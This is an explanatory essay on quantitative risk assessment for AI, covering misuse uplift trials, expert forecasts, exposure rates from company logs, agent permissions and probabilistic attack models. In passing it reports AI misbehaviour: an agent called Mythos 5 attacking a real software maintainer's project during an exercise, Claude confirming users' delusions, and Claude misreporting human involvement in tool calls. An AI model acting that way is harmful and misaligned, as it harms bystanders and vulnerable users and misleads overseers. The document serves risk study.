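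The delay may matter a lot for the laboratory result. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND studied the participants' conversations with AI and found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. Better advice would remove one cause of failure, but only a new trial can show how many beginners would then complete the laboratory work.

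The expert curve also goes out of date once models can solve its hardest puzzle, which took people five and a half hours. All models that can solve it get the same estimate, even if some are much stronger than others. Extending the curve would require harder tasks and another round of expert estimates.

### Errors that experts share

Averaging experts' estimates cancels their individual errors but not the errors they share. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions of Active Site's results before Active Site published them. The forecasters were 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

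| | Predicted success without AI (median) | Predicted success with AI (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters erred in the same direction, so asking more people like them would not have helped much. The virologists were furthest off on both rates, but their two medians imply that AI would multiply success by only 1.3, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives for the core tasks. The virologists may have overestimated beginners more than they overestimated AI, although with only 17 people this could be luck.

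The same kind of error could affect the other studies. If the 25% starting point for the malware curve is wrong, the estimates experts built on it are probably wrong too. Amazon's scores depend on experts judging whether a beginner's plan would work, which is close to the question the virologists got wrong.

### From one step to a completed attack

Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and participants practiced the tasks separately instead of carrying out one continuous project. Murray and colleagues' experts likewise estimated one step of a longer scenario, and they assumed that the criminals had access to the model's full abilities. The chance of completing the whole cyberattack is

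P(attack succeeds) = P(entry) × P(malware works, given entry) × P(goal reached, given both)

Suppose the chances of entry and of reaching the goal are 20% and 50%. If AI raises the chance of success at the middle step from 25% to 50%, the attack's overall chance of success doubles from 2.5% to 5%. This assumes the other two steps stay the same. AI might improve those as well, and the gains would multiply. Or the extra attackers who get through the middle step might be less skilled and more likely to fail afterwards, which would reduce the gain.

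Forecasters expect AI to increase the risk of actual harm by a smaller factor than it increases success in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which AI raised success fivefold, from 5% to 25%. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) accordingly treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which also has to cover attackers' behavior and the damage they do.

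### Testing people, AI and the two together

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety tests should measure what people can do with a model. Benchmarks leave the user out. Red teamers try to get harmful output from a model, usually stop when they get it, and rarely compare the result with what people can do using ordinary tools. The paper recommends testing people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same tasks.

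Testing AI alone helps to explain a weak result among people using it. In Zhang's study, AI alone scored 60.5% on a laboratory-knowledge benchmark, while people with AI scored 42.2%, so the models could have helped participants more than they did. This gap may close as users gain experience. On another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, people with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. But some participants had found questions from that exam online, which may explain part of their advantage.

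Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, for example a fivefold increase. They also prefer lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. Amazon's rule follows the opposite policy. Active Site's trial is quite informative by the fivefold standard, since its confidence interval has an upper bound of 2.62. Whether a twofold uplift would be tolerable depends partly on how many attackers have access to the model.

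They prefer to measure the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. If someone succeeds with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that AI has made something newly possible. But this can easily happen by chance. With groups the size of Active Site's and a true success rate of 1% in both, there is about a 25% chance that someone in the AI group succeeds and nobody in the other group does. The difference in success rates, with its confidence interval, would be a safer guide.

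Since researchers cannot ask people to carry out real attacks, they need harmless tasks that predict success at dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking how well a substitute task predicts performance on other, similar tasks. One standard they offer is that the substitute should explain more than a quarter of the variation in that performance, which could still leave almost three-quarters unexplained.

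They also propose predicting a new model's uplift from a weighted combination of benchmark scores, using past trials to set the weights. Developers could then run full trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying. Researchers have little data for setting the weights because there have been only a handful of trials so far, and a benchmark cannot measure further improvement once models have mastered it.

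The case for testing people and AI together is strongest where the person still has to do much of the work, as in a laboratory. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project suggests that in hacking, a model may be able to do nearly all of the work. For such attacks, the result of the AI-only condition may be the best available estimate of what a beginner could achieve, since the beginner would only have to start the model and give it a target.

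## Exposure assessment for AI systems

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps an attacker who already has it, but not how many attackers have it, how often they use it or whom they attack. Those questions belong to exposure assessment, the third of the Red Book's four steps. Similar questions arise about teenagers who confide in a chatbot and strangers who receive an AI agent's emails.

*Review of human health exposure assessment frameworks in the United States* (Nembhard, Boles et al., 2026) defines exposure as contact between a person and something harmful, described by its magnitude, frequency, duration and pathway. Of the 99 published approaches it reviews, some start by defining the population, some by collecting data and some by setting the assessment's purpose. The review's own framework starts with the purpose, because the purpose determines which data to collect. AI developers,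 by contrast, have mostly worked from data they already had in their own logs.

Each item on the Red Book's list has a counterpart for AI.

| Question about benzene | Question about an AI system |
| --- | --- |
| How concentrated is the vapor? | Which model version are people using, and with what instructions? |
| How long does the exposure last? | How long are the sessions, and for how many months do they continue? |
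| Is it steady, or does it come in peaks? | How many sessions are there, and how closely spaced? |
| Does it arrive by air, food or skin? | Does a person read the output, or does the model act through tools, and with what permissions? |
| Is there ventilation or a mask? | Which filters and approval steps stand between the model and the harm? |
| How many people are exposed? | How many users, third parties and institutions are exposed? |
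| Are any of them children, or ill? | Are any of them minors, people in crisis, or institutions with weak security? |

### Three groups and their denominators

The denominator of a harm rate is the number of chances for harm to occur. The groups exposed to harm from AI systems include users, people affected by what users and AI agents do, and institutions that attackers target. A denominator that suits one group can produce misleading rates for the others.

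Assessments of user exposure should count people over time. A chatbot that leaves one user in a thousand dependent after a year has harmed 1,000 out of a million, whether those million people held ten million conversations or a billion. The rate of harm per conversation, however, would be a hundred times lower with a billion conversations.

Users and agents can affect people who may never have opened a chatbot, such as the maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked or a man whose girlfriend sends him a message written by a chatbot. Counts of accounts leave these people out. A developer can use the number of attacks per thousand agent sessions to judge how well the agent behaves. A maintainer would rather know how many attacks to expect in a year, which also depends on how many agents are running and how many projects they could choose from.

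A hospital that doesn't use AI is still exposed to attackers who do. Suppose 20 criminal groups together make 600 attempts a year on 6,000 hospitals. Each hospital can then expect an attempt about once in ten years. If legitimate use of the attackers' AI model doubles, the share of queries that serve attacks falls by about half, but the hospitals' exposure stays the same. Published data are thinnest for non-users. The Google DeepMind team analyzed 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, but that figure can't be converted into a rate without a count of attackers or targets.

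### Rates from company logs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how often signs of serious distress appear in ChatGPT's traffic.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
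| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Of 800 million users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count them twice. The rate also depends on whether the denominator is users or messages. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about one user in 1,400 but only one message in 10,000. If these users write as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages contains such a sign.

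These rates measure distress among users, not harm from ChatGPT, and OpenAI points out that distress exists in every society. The National Research Council also wanted exposure assessment to identify especially susceptible groups, such as pregnant women, the very young and people in poor health, and these rates fit that purpose. An assessor would next need to know how many distressed users received a bad reply. OpenAI estimated that an October 2025 update cut the rate of substandard replies in mental health conversations by 65% compared with the August version, but it published neither the old rate nor the new one.

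OpenAI's test results don't fill the gap, because the company deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to make the models fail. The results also aren't a reliable guide to the size of the improvement. The first column of figures is calculated from the published test scores, and the second is OpenAI's estimate from real use.

| Subject | Fall in substandard replies, hard tests | Fall in substandard replies, real traffic |
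| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | About 80% |

Sharma and colleagues examined the model's behavior as well as the user's state. They studied "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

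The most common severe problem was that Claude confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, which happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. Since transcripts seldom show what a person values or does next, these ratings describe only the potential for harm. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. In 0.018%, there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, such as sending a message and regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

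The rate of moderate or severe potential varied widely by subject. It was about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those on health, and under 1% in those on software, which made up roughly 40% of the traffic. If programmers doubled their use and nobody else changed theirs, the overall rate would fall, but a person asking about a marriage would be no safer. Third parties appear in these data only as people being discussed. When Claude encouraged a doubtful belief, it was most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling, and that person had no chance to reply.

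Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting beliefs. Their estimate applies the rate from one company's product to another's traffic. A chatbot that people use less for programming and more for personal matters would probably have a higher rate.

### What automated classification can miss

Rates this low are hard to measure with an imperfect classifier. If t is the true rate, s is the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake, then

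flagged rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Suppose the true rate is 0.02%, and the classifier catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags one harmless case in 2,000. It would correctly flag 0.018% and wrongly flag 0.05%, for a total of about 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. Nearly three-quarters of the flags would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it gave no error rates with its estimates, so outsiders cannot judge how far off they might be.

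Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human ratings, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of the human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only in the severe cases, which matter most. The screening model also lost slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. It removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, which makes sense in a study of harm to users, but an assessor of cyberattacks would need those conversations.

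Privacy limits how many conversations people can check. In another study of Claude's use, Anthropic compared its classifier with human raters only on conversations that users had chosen to share, for example by submitting feedback. People who send feedback may not be typical users. Anthropic also found that the boundaries between categories were fuzzy, since a single conversation about trouble at work might include both career coaching and signs of burnout. In the disempowerment study, one Claude model graded conversations with other Claude models, and models with similar training may miss the same problems.

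Some harms can't be seen in any single conversation. The classifier read each conversation separately, so it could miss someone who asks for the same reassurance in 50 short chats. A reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a post announcing the study, raised a harder case, in which good advice subtly erodes people's habit of deciding for themselves, even though each conversation would look helpful. User complaints are unlikely to reveal the problem, because users rated flagged conversations more favorably than average.

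### Asking people instead

Surveys can estimate how many people use AI across all products. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Daily use ranged from about 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain to almost 40% in Brazil. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup could not determine whether loneliness led to this use or resulted from it.

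Surveys of similar people can produce different results. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* reports daily use by 36% of American teenagers, well above Gallup's figure, though the ages and questions differ. The numbers also change quickly. AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots* describes two surveys by the research institute RAND, less than a year apart, in which the share of young people who turned to chatbots when sad, angry or stressed rose from around 13% to 19%.

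Estimates of companionship vary most because researchers count different things. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) used a poll of 4,268 people to estimate that 27% of American adults online have social interactions with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that under 10% of people aged 25 to 34 feel an emotional bond with an AI, and no other age group has a higher rate. OpenAI puts heightened attachment at 0.15% of users in a given week. These figures are compatible, since many people try a chatbot as a companion but few become strongly attached in any one week.

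An assessor should use the exposure figure that matches the dose-response study. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people talked to a chatbot every weekday, so the relevant population is people who do so about that often. The 33% who have ever used AI as a companion would greatly overstate that population. The 4% of Kirk's participants who had been using AI daily for company or support are a closer match. For attacks on institutions, surveys are of little use because criminals have good reason to lie.

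### Permissions as a route of exposure

An AI agent's permissions determine whom it can affect and how. A model that can only write text affects the world through whoever reads that text. A model that can send email can reach anyone with an email address, and one with open internet access can reach the maintainer of any public software project.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines which permissions agents have in real use. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from customers who build their own products on Claude, and had Claude classify each one. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Checks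 showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit.

The most worrying calls are irreversible ones that no person or safeguard can stop. Their share of all calls cannot be calculated from the separate percentages. It could be zero if customers always require approval for irreversible actions, or as much as 0.8% if they never do. The National Research Council raised a related problem with chemical mixtures. Cigarette smoke and asbestos together cause far more cancer than the data on each alone would suggest, so an assessor has to know how many people are exposed to both.

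The same person may also grant wider permissions over time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, newer users let it work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in around 9% of turns (periods of work before the agent stops) compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still monitoring it. The median turn remained about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from about 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Although most turns are short, Anthropic reported in a later study that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

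Anthropic could not link its customers' tool calls into sessions, so it could not measure how many sessions included an irreversible action. If these actions were spread evenly, about 55% of sessions with 100 calls would include at least one, but if they were concentrated in a few products, most sessions would include none. The company also could not distinguish real use from testing. It suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security evaluations, which are demonstrations and would inflate an estimate of real exposure if counted.

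The tests that reveal hazards, such as AISI's test of Mythos 5, often grant permissions that are rare in use. To go from such a test to real use, an assessor has to divide sessions by setting:

expected attacks = Σ (sessions in setting i × attack rate in setting i)

AISI's test found an attack rate of about 21% in one setting. If one real session in 100,000 matches that setting, it contributes about 2 attacks per million sessions. If one in 1,000 does, it contributes about 200. An assessor cannot determine from Anthropic's analysis of single calls which assumption is closer, so the estimate could be off by a factor of a hundred even if the attack rate were exactly right.

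### Driverless cars and the mile

Driverless cars have a much better denominator, because Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, counts the miles its cars travel without a driver. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that over 271 million such miles, the cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of an 82% reduction. Together, the figures imply about 185 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, compared with about 1,026, or 3.8 per million miles, for human drivers.

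A mile works well as a unit of exposure because odometers count it exactly, it applies to human drivers too, and driving twice as far brings roughly twice the chances to crash. The endpoint is also a real injury, whereas most of the chatbot studies count worrying text. Outsiders can also check the result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 64 crashes. Given chance variation in a count that size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.0 and 1.6 crashes per million miles, still far below the human rate.

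Risk per mile can differ between cities, however. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the overall result, so an average from elsewhere may not apply to a city considering robotaxis. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless operation are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. A lower injury rate per mile reduces total injuries only if robotaxi trips replace human driving, because trips that nobody would otherwise have made add injuries even at an 82% lower rate.

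### What would count as a mile for AI

For a chatbot that gives advice, the unit of exposure equivalent to a mile driven might be one answered question. Nurses and lawyers answer questions too, so assessors could compare how often they and the chatbot give advice that leads to harm. The questions would have to be similar, because one about chest pain carries more risk than one about a recipe. For attachment to a chatbot, a better unit would be a month of use at a stated number of minutes a day, compared with a month in the life of a similar person who does not use chatbots.

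Tool calls are easy to count but are a poor unit of exposure for agents. One call may read a file and another may transfer money, and human employees' work isn't measured in tool calls. An hour of human work would be a better unit. METR already rates tasks by how long they take people, and Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours about half the time. Assessors could count deleted files, security flaws or wrongful payments per thousand hours' worth of work, and compare agents with employees doing the same jobs.

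Comparing agents with employees is less helpful for harms that employees almost never cause. Few programmers would attack a stranger's project to finish an exercise, so the human rate is close to zero and hard to measure. An assessor could still report the agent's rate per thousand hours. For institutions under attack, the natural measure is still attempts per institution per year, rather than attempts per hour or per question.

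### Logs, downloads and new versions

Even with an agreed unit, someone has to count exposure, and OpenAI and Anthropic hold the records of how people use their models. For the usage figures they have published, they also chose the definitions and ran the classifiers. They have good reason to keep transcripts private, but without their cooperation, no outside group can do for ChatGPT what the insurers' institute did for Waymo. Definitions may also change, and OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with its first. Sharma and colleagues have made comparisons between companies easier by publishing their classifier instructions, which other companies could run on their own conversations.

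Exposure is harder to assess for open-weight models, because people can run downloaded copies on their own machines and the developer receives no record of that use. Surveys can capture some ordinary use, but they miss attackers, who have a motive to choose a model that nobody monitors. The available logs may therefore be least complete for the use that most threatens institutions.

Exposure figures also go out of date within months. About 60% of the conversations in the December 2025 sample were with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A count of sessions is hard to use without the model version, because attack rates can differ between versions as much as they did between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. In conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. New Claude models came out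 at about that time, but the kind of people sending feedback may have changed too, and Sharma and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Nembhard and colleagues recommend repeating exposure assessments periodically, even in workplaces where the chemical stays the same. For AI, the minimum would be a running count of sessions by model version and by the permissions granted, which developers are best placed to publish.

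## Risk characterization for AI

Once an assessor has a dose-response curve and knows how many people receive each dose, the fourth step combines them. The benzene calculation was a single multiplication, because everyone in the imagined city breathed the same air and the curve was a straight line. Without those simplifications, the formula is

expected extra cases = N × Σ f(d) × [P(d) − P(0)]

where N is the number of people exposed, f(d) is the share of them at dose d, P(d) is the probability of the effect at that dose, and P(0) is the background rate. The sum is the response above background, averaged over everyone's dose.

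Averaging the doses first and looking up the response once is easier, but it works only if the dose-response curve is a straight line. Suppose half the users of companion chatbots talk to a cold one, at −0.44 on the warmth scale that Kirk and colleagues used, and half talk to a very warm one, at 1. The average warmth is 0.28, a level that no user encounters. Because attachment peaked at moderate warmth, attachment at the average could be higher than in either half.

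### An illustrative estimate of distress at parting

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues provides enough numbers to try the formula on AI companionship. The result is only an illustration because it extrapolates linearly from the response in one British trial, which did not establish that the response is linear.

Take a country with 50 million adults. Before the trial, 4% of the participants were using AI every day for company or support, which here would be two million people. The typical AI model of 2025 had a warmth of 0.28. The endpoint is the pattern in which someone likes the AI less over time but grows sadder when the week's conversations end. One more person in every 23 showed it with a warm model than with a cold one, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. The warm doses averaged 0.75 and the cold ones −0.75, so a straight line between them rises by 4.3/1.5, or 2.9 points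 per unit of warmth. Compared with a neutral model, the typical one then adds

2,000,000 × 0.28 × 0.029 ≈ 16,000 people

| Change to the calculation | Extra people with the pattern |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 16,000 |
| Typical warmth at either end of its margin of error (0.22 or 0.39) | 13,000 or 23,000 |
| Background is a cold model (−0.75) instead of a neutral one | 60,000 |
| Population is everyone who used AI for company in the past year (33%) | 130,000 |

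The margin of error affects the estimate least. The choice of background changes it almost fourfold, and counting occasional users as daily users changes it eightfold. No row compares people who had a chatbot with people who didn't, because everyone in the trial had one.

These 16,000 people are sad when a conversation ends, but they aren't ill. For emotional health, the trial's best estimate of the difference between warm and cold models was zero, with a margin of 0.05 SD either way. Scaling down to a warmth of 0.28 reduces the margin to about 0.01 SD. If scores follow a bell curve and a tenth of the two million daily users fall below some cutoff for illness, a shift of 0.01 SD would move about 3,000 users across it, so the estimated change in the number of ill users is zero, give or take 3,000.

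### From attempts to damage

For misuse, assessors use a different product:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × P(every step succeeds) × damage per success

The approach comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear plants, where the worst accidents are too rare for their probability to be estimated from past cases. Analysts break such an accident into smaller events whose probabilities they can estimate. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a loss of coolant, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

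The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind in 1975. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, the study drew intense criticism, and the commission partially rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had traced much of the danger to seemingly minor events, and such events led to the Three Mile Island accident that same year.

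In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published a six-step version for AI.

1. Choose the scenarios. Classifying cyberattacks by attacker, target and method gives 560 combinations. The team kept nine that it considered realistic, representative and likely to benefit from AI.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself a product of steps such as breaking in and spreading through the network.
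3. Estimate every factor without AI, using crime statistics and past cases, and have a specialist review the values. To test this review, the team falsified three of 12 probabilities before sending them to one reviewer, who objected to all three.
4. Choose a measurable indicator for each factor. The team used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The second consists of real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them.
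5. Ask experts what each factor would be if the attackers had an AI that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. Experts give a range for each factor as well as a best guess. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times, which produces a distribution of totals.

The fourth step is the loosest. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people), although one of the nine scenarios is a phishing fraud. For ransom negotiations, the team fell back on Cybench because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well the attacker can encrypt the victim's files.

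### Ransomware against small companies

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to all nine scenarios and prints one baseline in full. Criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through a flaw in a public web application, steal data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Nine steps can fail:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

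In order, the attackers have to get in, run their code, gain administrator rights, explore the network, spread through it, collect data, keep control of their malware, send the data out and encrypt the files. A success costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom. The second figure is an average, because only about 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay around $550,000. With ten groups making 200 attempts each,

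10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The team checked this against other data. The ransoms come to about $210,000 a year per gang member before costs, which seems plausible. If all of the roughly 3,000 people who commit this kind of crime earned as much, global ransom payments would be about $600 million, not far from the $813 million that the analytics company Chainalysis reported for 2024. The check limits how wrong the product can be, but it doesn't reveal errors that cancel out, such as assuming twice as many attempts and half the success rate.

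With AI, the estimates for this scenario become very wide. These come from experts simulated by an AI, not from people.

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve both benchmarks completely | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is 200 times the bottom. The number of criminal groups alone runs from about 4 to 58.

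The team measures uplift by comparing means. The $102 million baseline is the product of each factor's most likely value, and the $103 million is the peak of a distribution with a long upper tail, whose mean lies well above its peak. The small difference between these two figures therefore does not show that AI made no difference.

By that comparison, the AI of October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Expected losses fell in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might mislead or slow down such attackers. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even when the best guess stays the same. So at least part of the fall comes from how they express uncertainty.

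The increases came from AI bringing in more attackers in some scenarios and raising the damage or the success rate in others. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions. AI has also improved a great deal since October 2025, so the second row of the table may now be the better guide.

### Experts played by an AI

Of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team invited, nine took part. They assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert over two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented professionals, such as one who tests companies' defenses by attacking them. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

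Both panels estimated the small-company scenario, so the team could compare them. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of the numbers of attackers and attempts and of the damage were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because these factors are multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

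The human ranges also widened for more capable AI, as one would expect when people guess about something they have never seen, but the simulated ranges didn't widen consistently. Some simulated estimates were lower for an AI that could solve harder tasks, although under the question's assumptions it could solve all the easier ones too. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a value a third of the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, apparently without noticing the baseline.

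The comparison doesn't show which panel is closer to the truth. If the human panel is, the method probably underestimates the other eight scenarios. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that simulated panels are cheap and fast, that other people can rerun and audit them, and that they can produce thousands of estimates. The SaferAI team could not have covered nine scenarios without a simulated panel, but five characters played by the same AI share its blind spots.

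### Forecasts of biological attacks

Forecasters have crime statistics for ransomware, but almost no past cases to count for engineered epidemics. Most estimates of the risk of engineered epidemics come from asking people what they would expect if some condition held.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

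| Condition | Median expert's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Because every such epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, 0.3% means at least 300 expected deaths a year and 1.5% means at least 1,500.

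Most of the participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. The risk isn't necessarily 1.5% now, because a forecaster who imagined an AI with that score may also have imagined one that makes beginners competent in a laboratory. Active Site's trial gave beginners o3, among other models, and did not detect such an effect. But capabilities arrived years earlier than the experts expected, which is a reason to think they underestimated what would come next.

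The condition about influenza is closer to the harm, so the forecast depends less on what each forecaster imagined. The result also fits the forecast that Parry and colleagues collected, in which a 20-point rise in beginners' laboratory success raised the annual risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. In both studies, each additional percentage point of successful beginners adds roughly 0.02 percentage points to the annual risk. The endpoints differ slightly, and similar kinds of people made both forecasts, so the agreement is stronger evidence that their views are consistent than that they are correct.

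Luca Righetti's 2025 work on bioterrorism uses a narrower condition, according to Murray and colleagues' summary. Righetti estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI increased the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. That estimate can't replace the 1.25% above, which covers half of all non-experts and every human cause, including accidents and organized groups.

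Righetti and John Halstead applied the same approach to computer worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2025). When respondents assumed that the AI capability in question was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti warn that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

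### Bands and Bayesian networks

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, avoid exact probabilities. Their assessors place likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude, on the grounds that nobody has the data to be more precise about events without precedent. Murray and colleagues quote the formula they suggest for likelihood:

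P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Rough bands let assessors consider far more risks. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can act on, and look for ways each could lead to harm, rather than starting from a few well-known attacks. By comparison, SaferAI's team spent months on nine scenarios.

The drawback of tenfold bands is that they are often too coarse to show what a decision-maker most wants to know. For example, a safeguard that halves the risk will usually leave it in the same band. Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their uncertainty. If an assessor can only place each of the three probabilities within a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

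A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. SaferAI's networks have a node for the benchmark score, with arrows to the factors that AI might change. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the advantages of a network are that it makes explicit that the later stages of an attack depend on the earlier ones, and that analysts can update the whole estimate when they get new evidence, such as a test result or an incident.

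Networks take a lot of work to fill in, however. A step that can succeed or fail and depends on three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities. With ten causes it needs 1,024. Analysts therefore leave out most of the possible arrows, and each omission is an assumption that two things don't affect each other.

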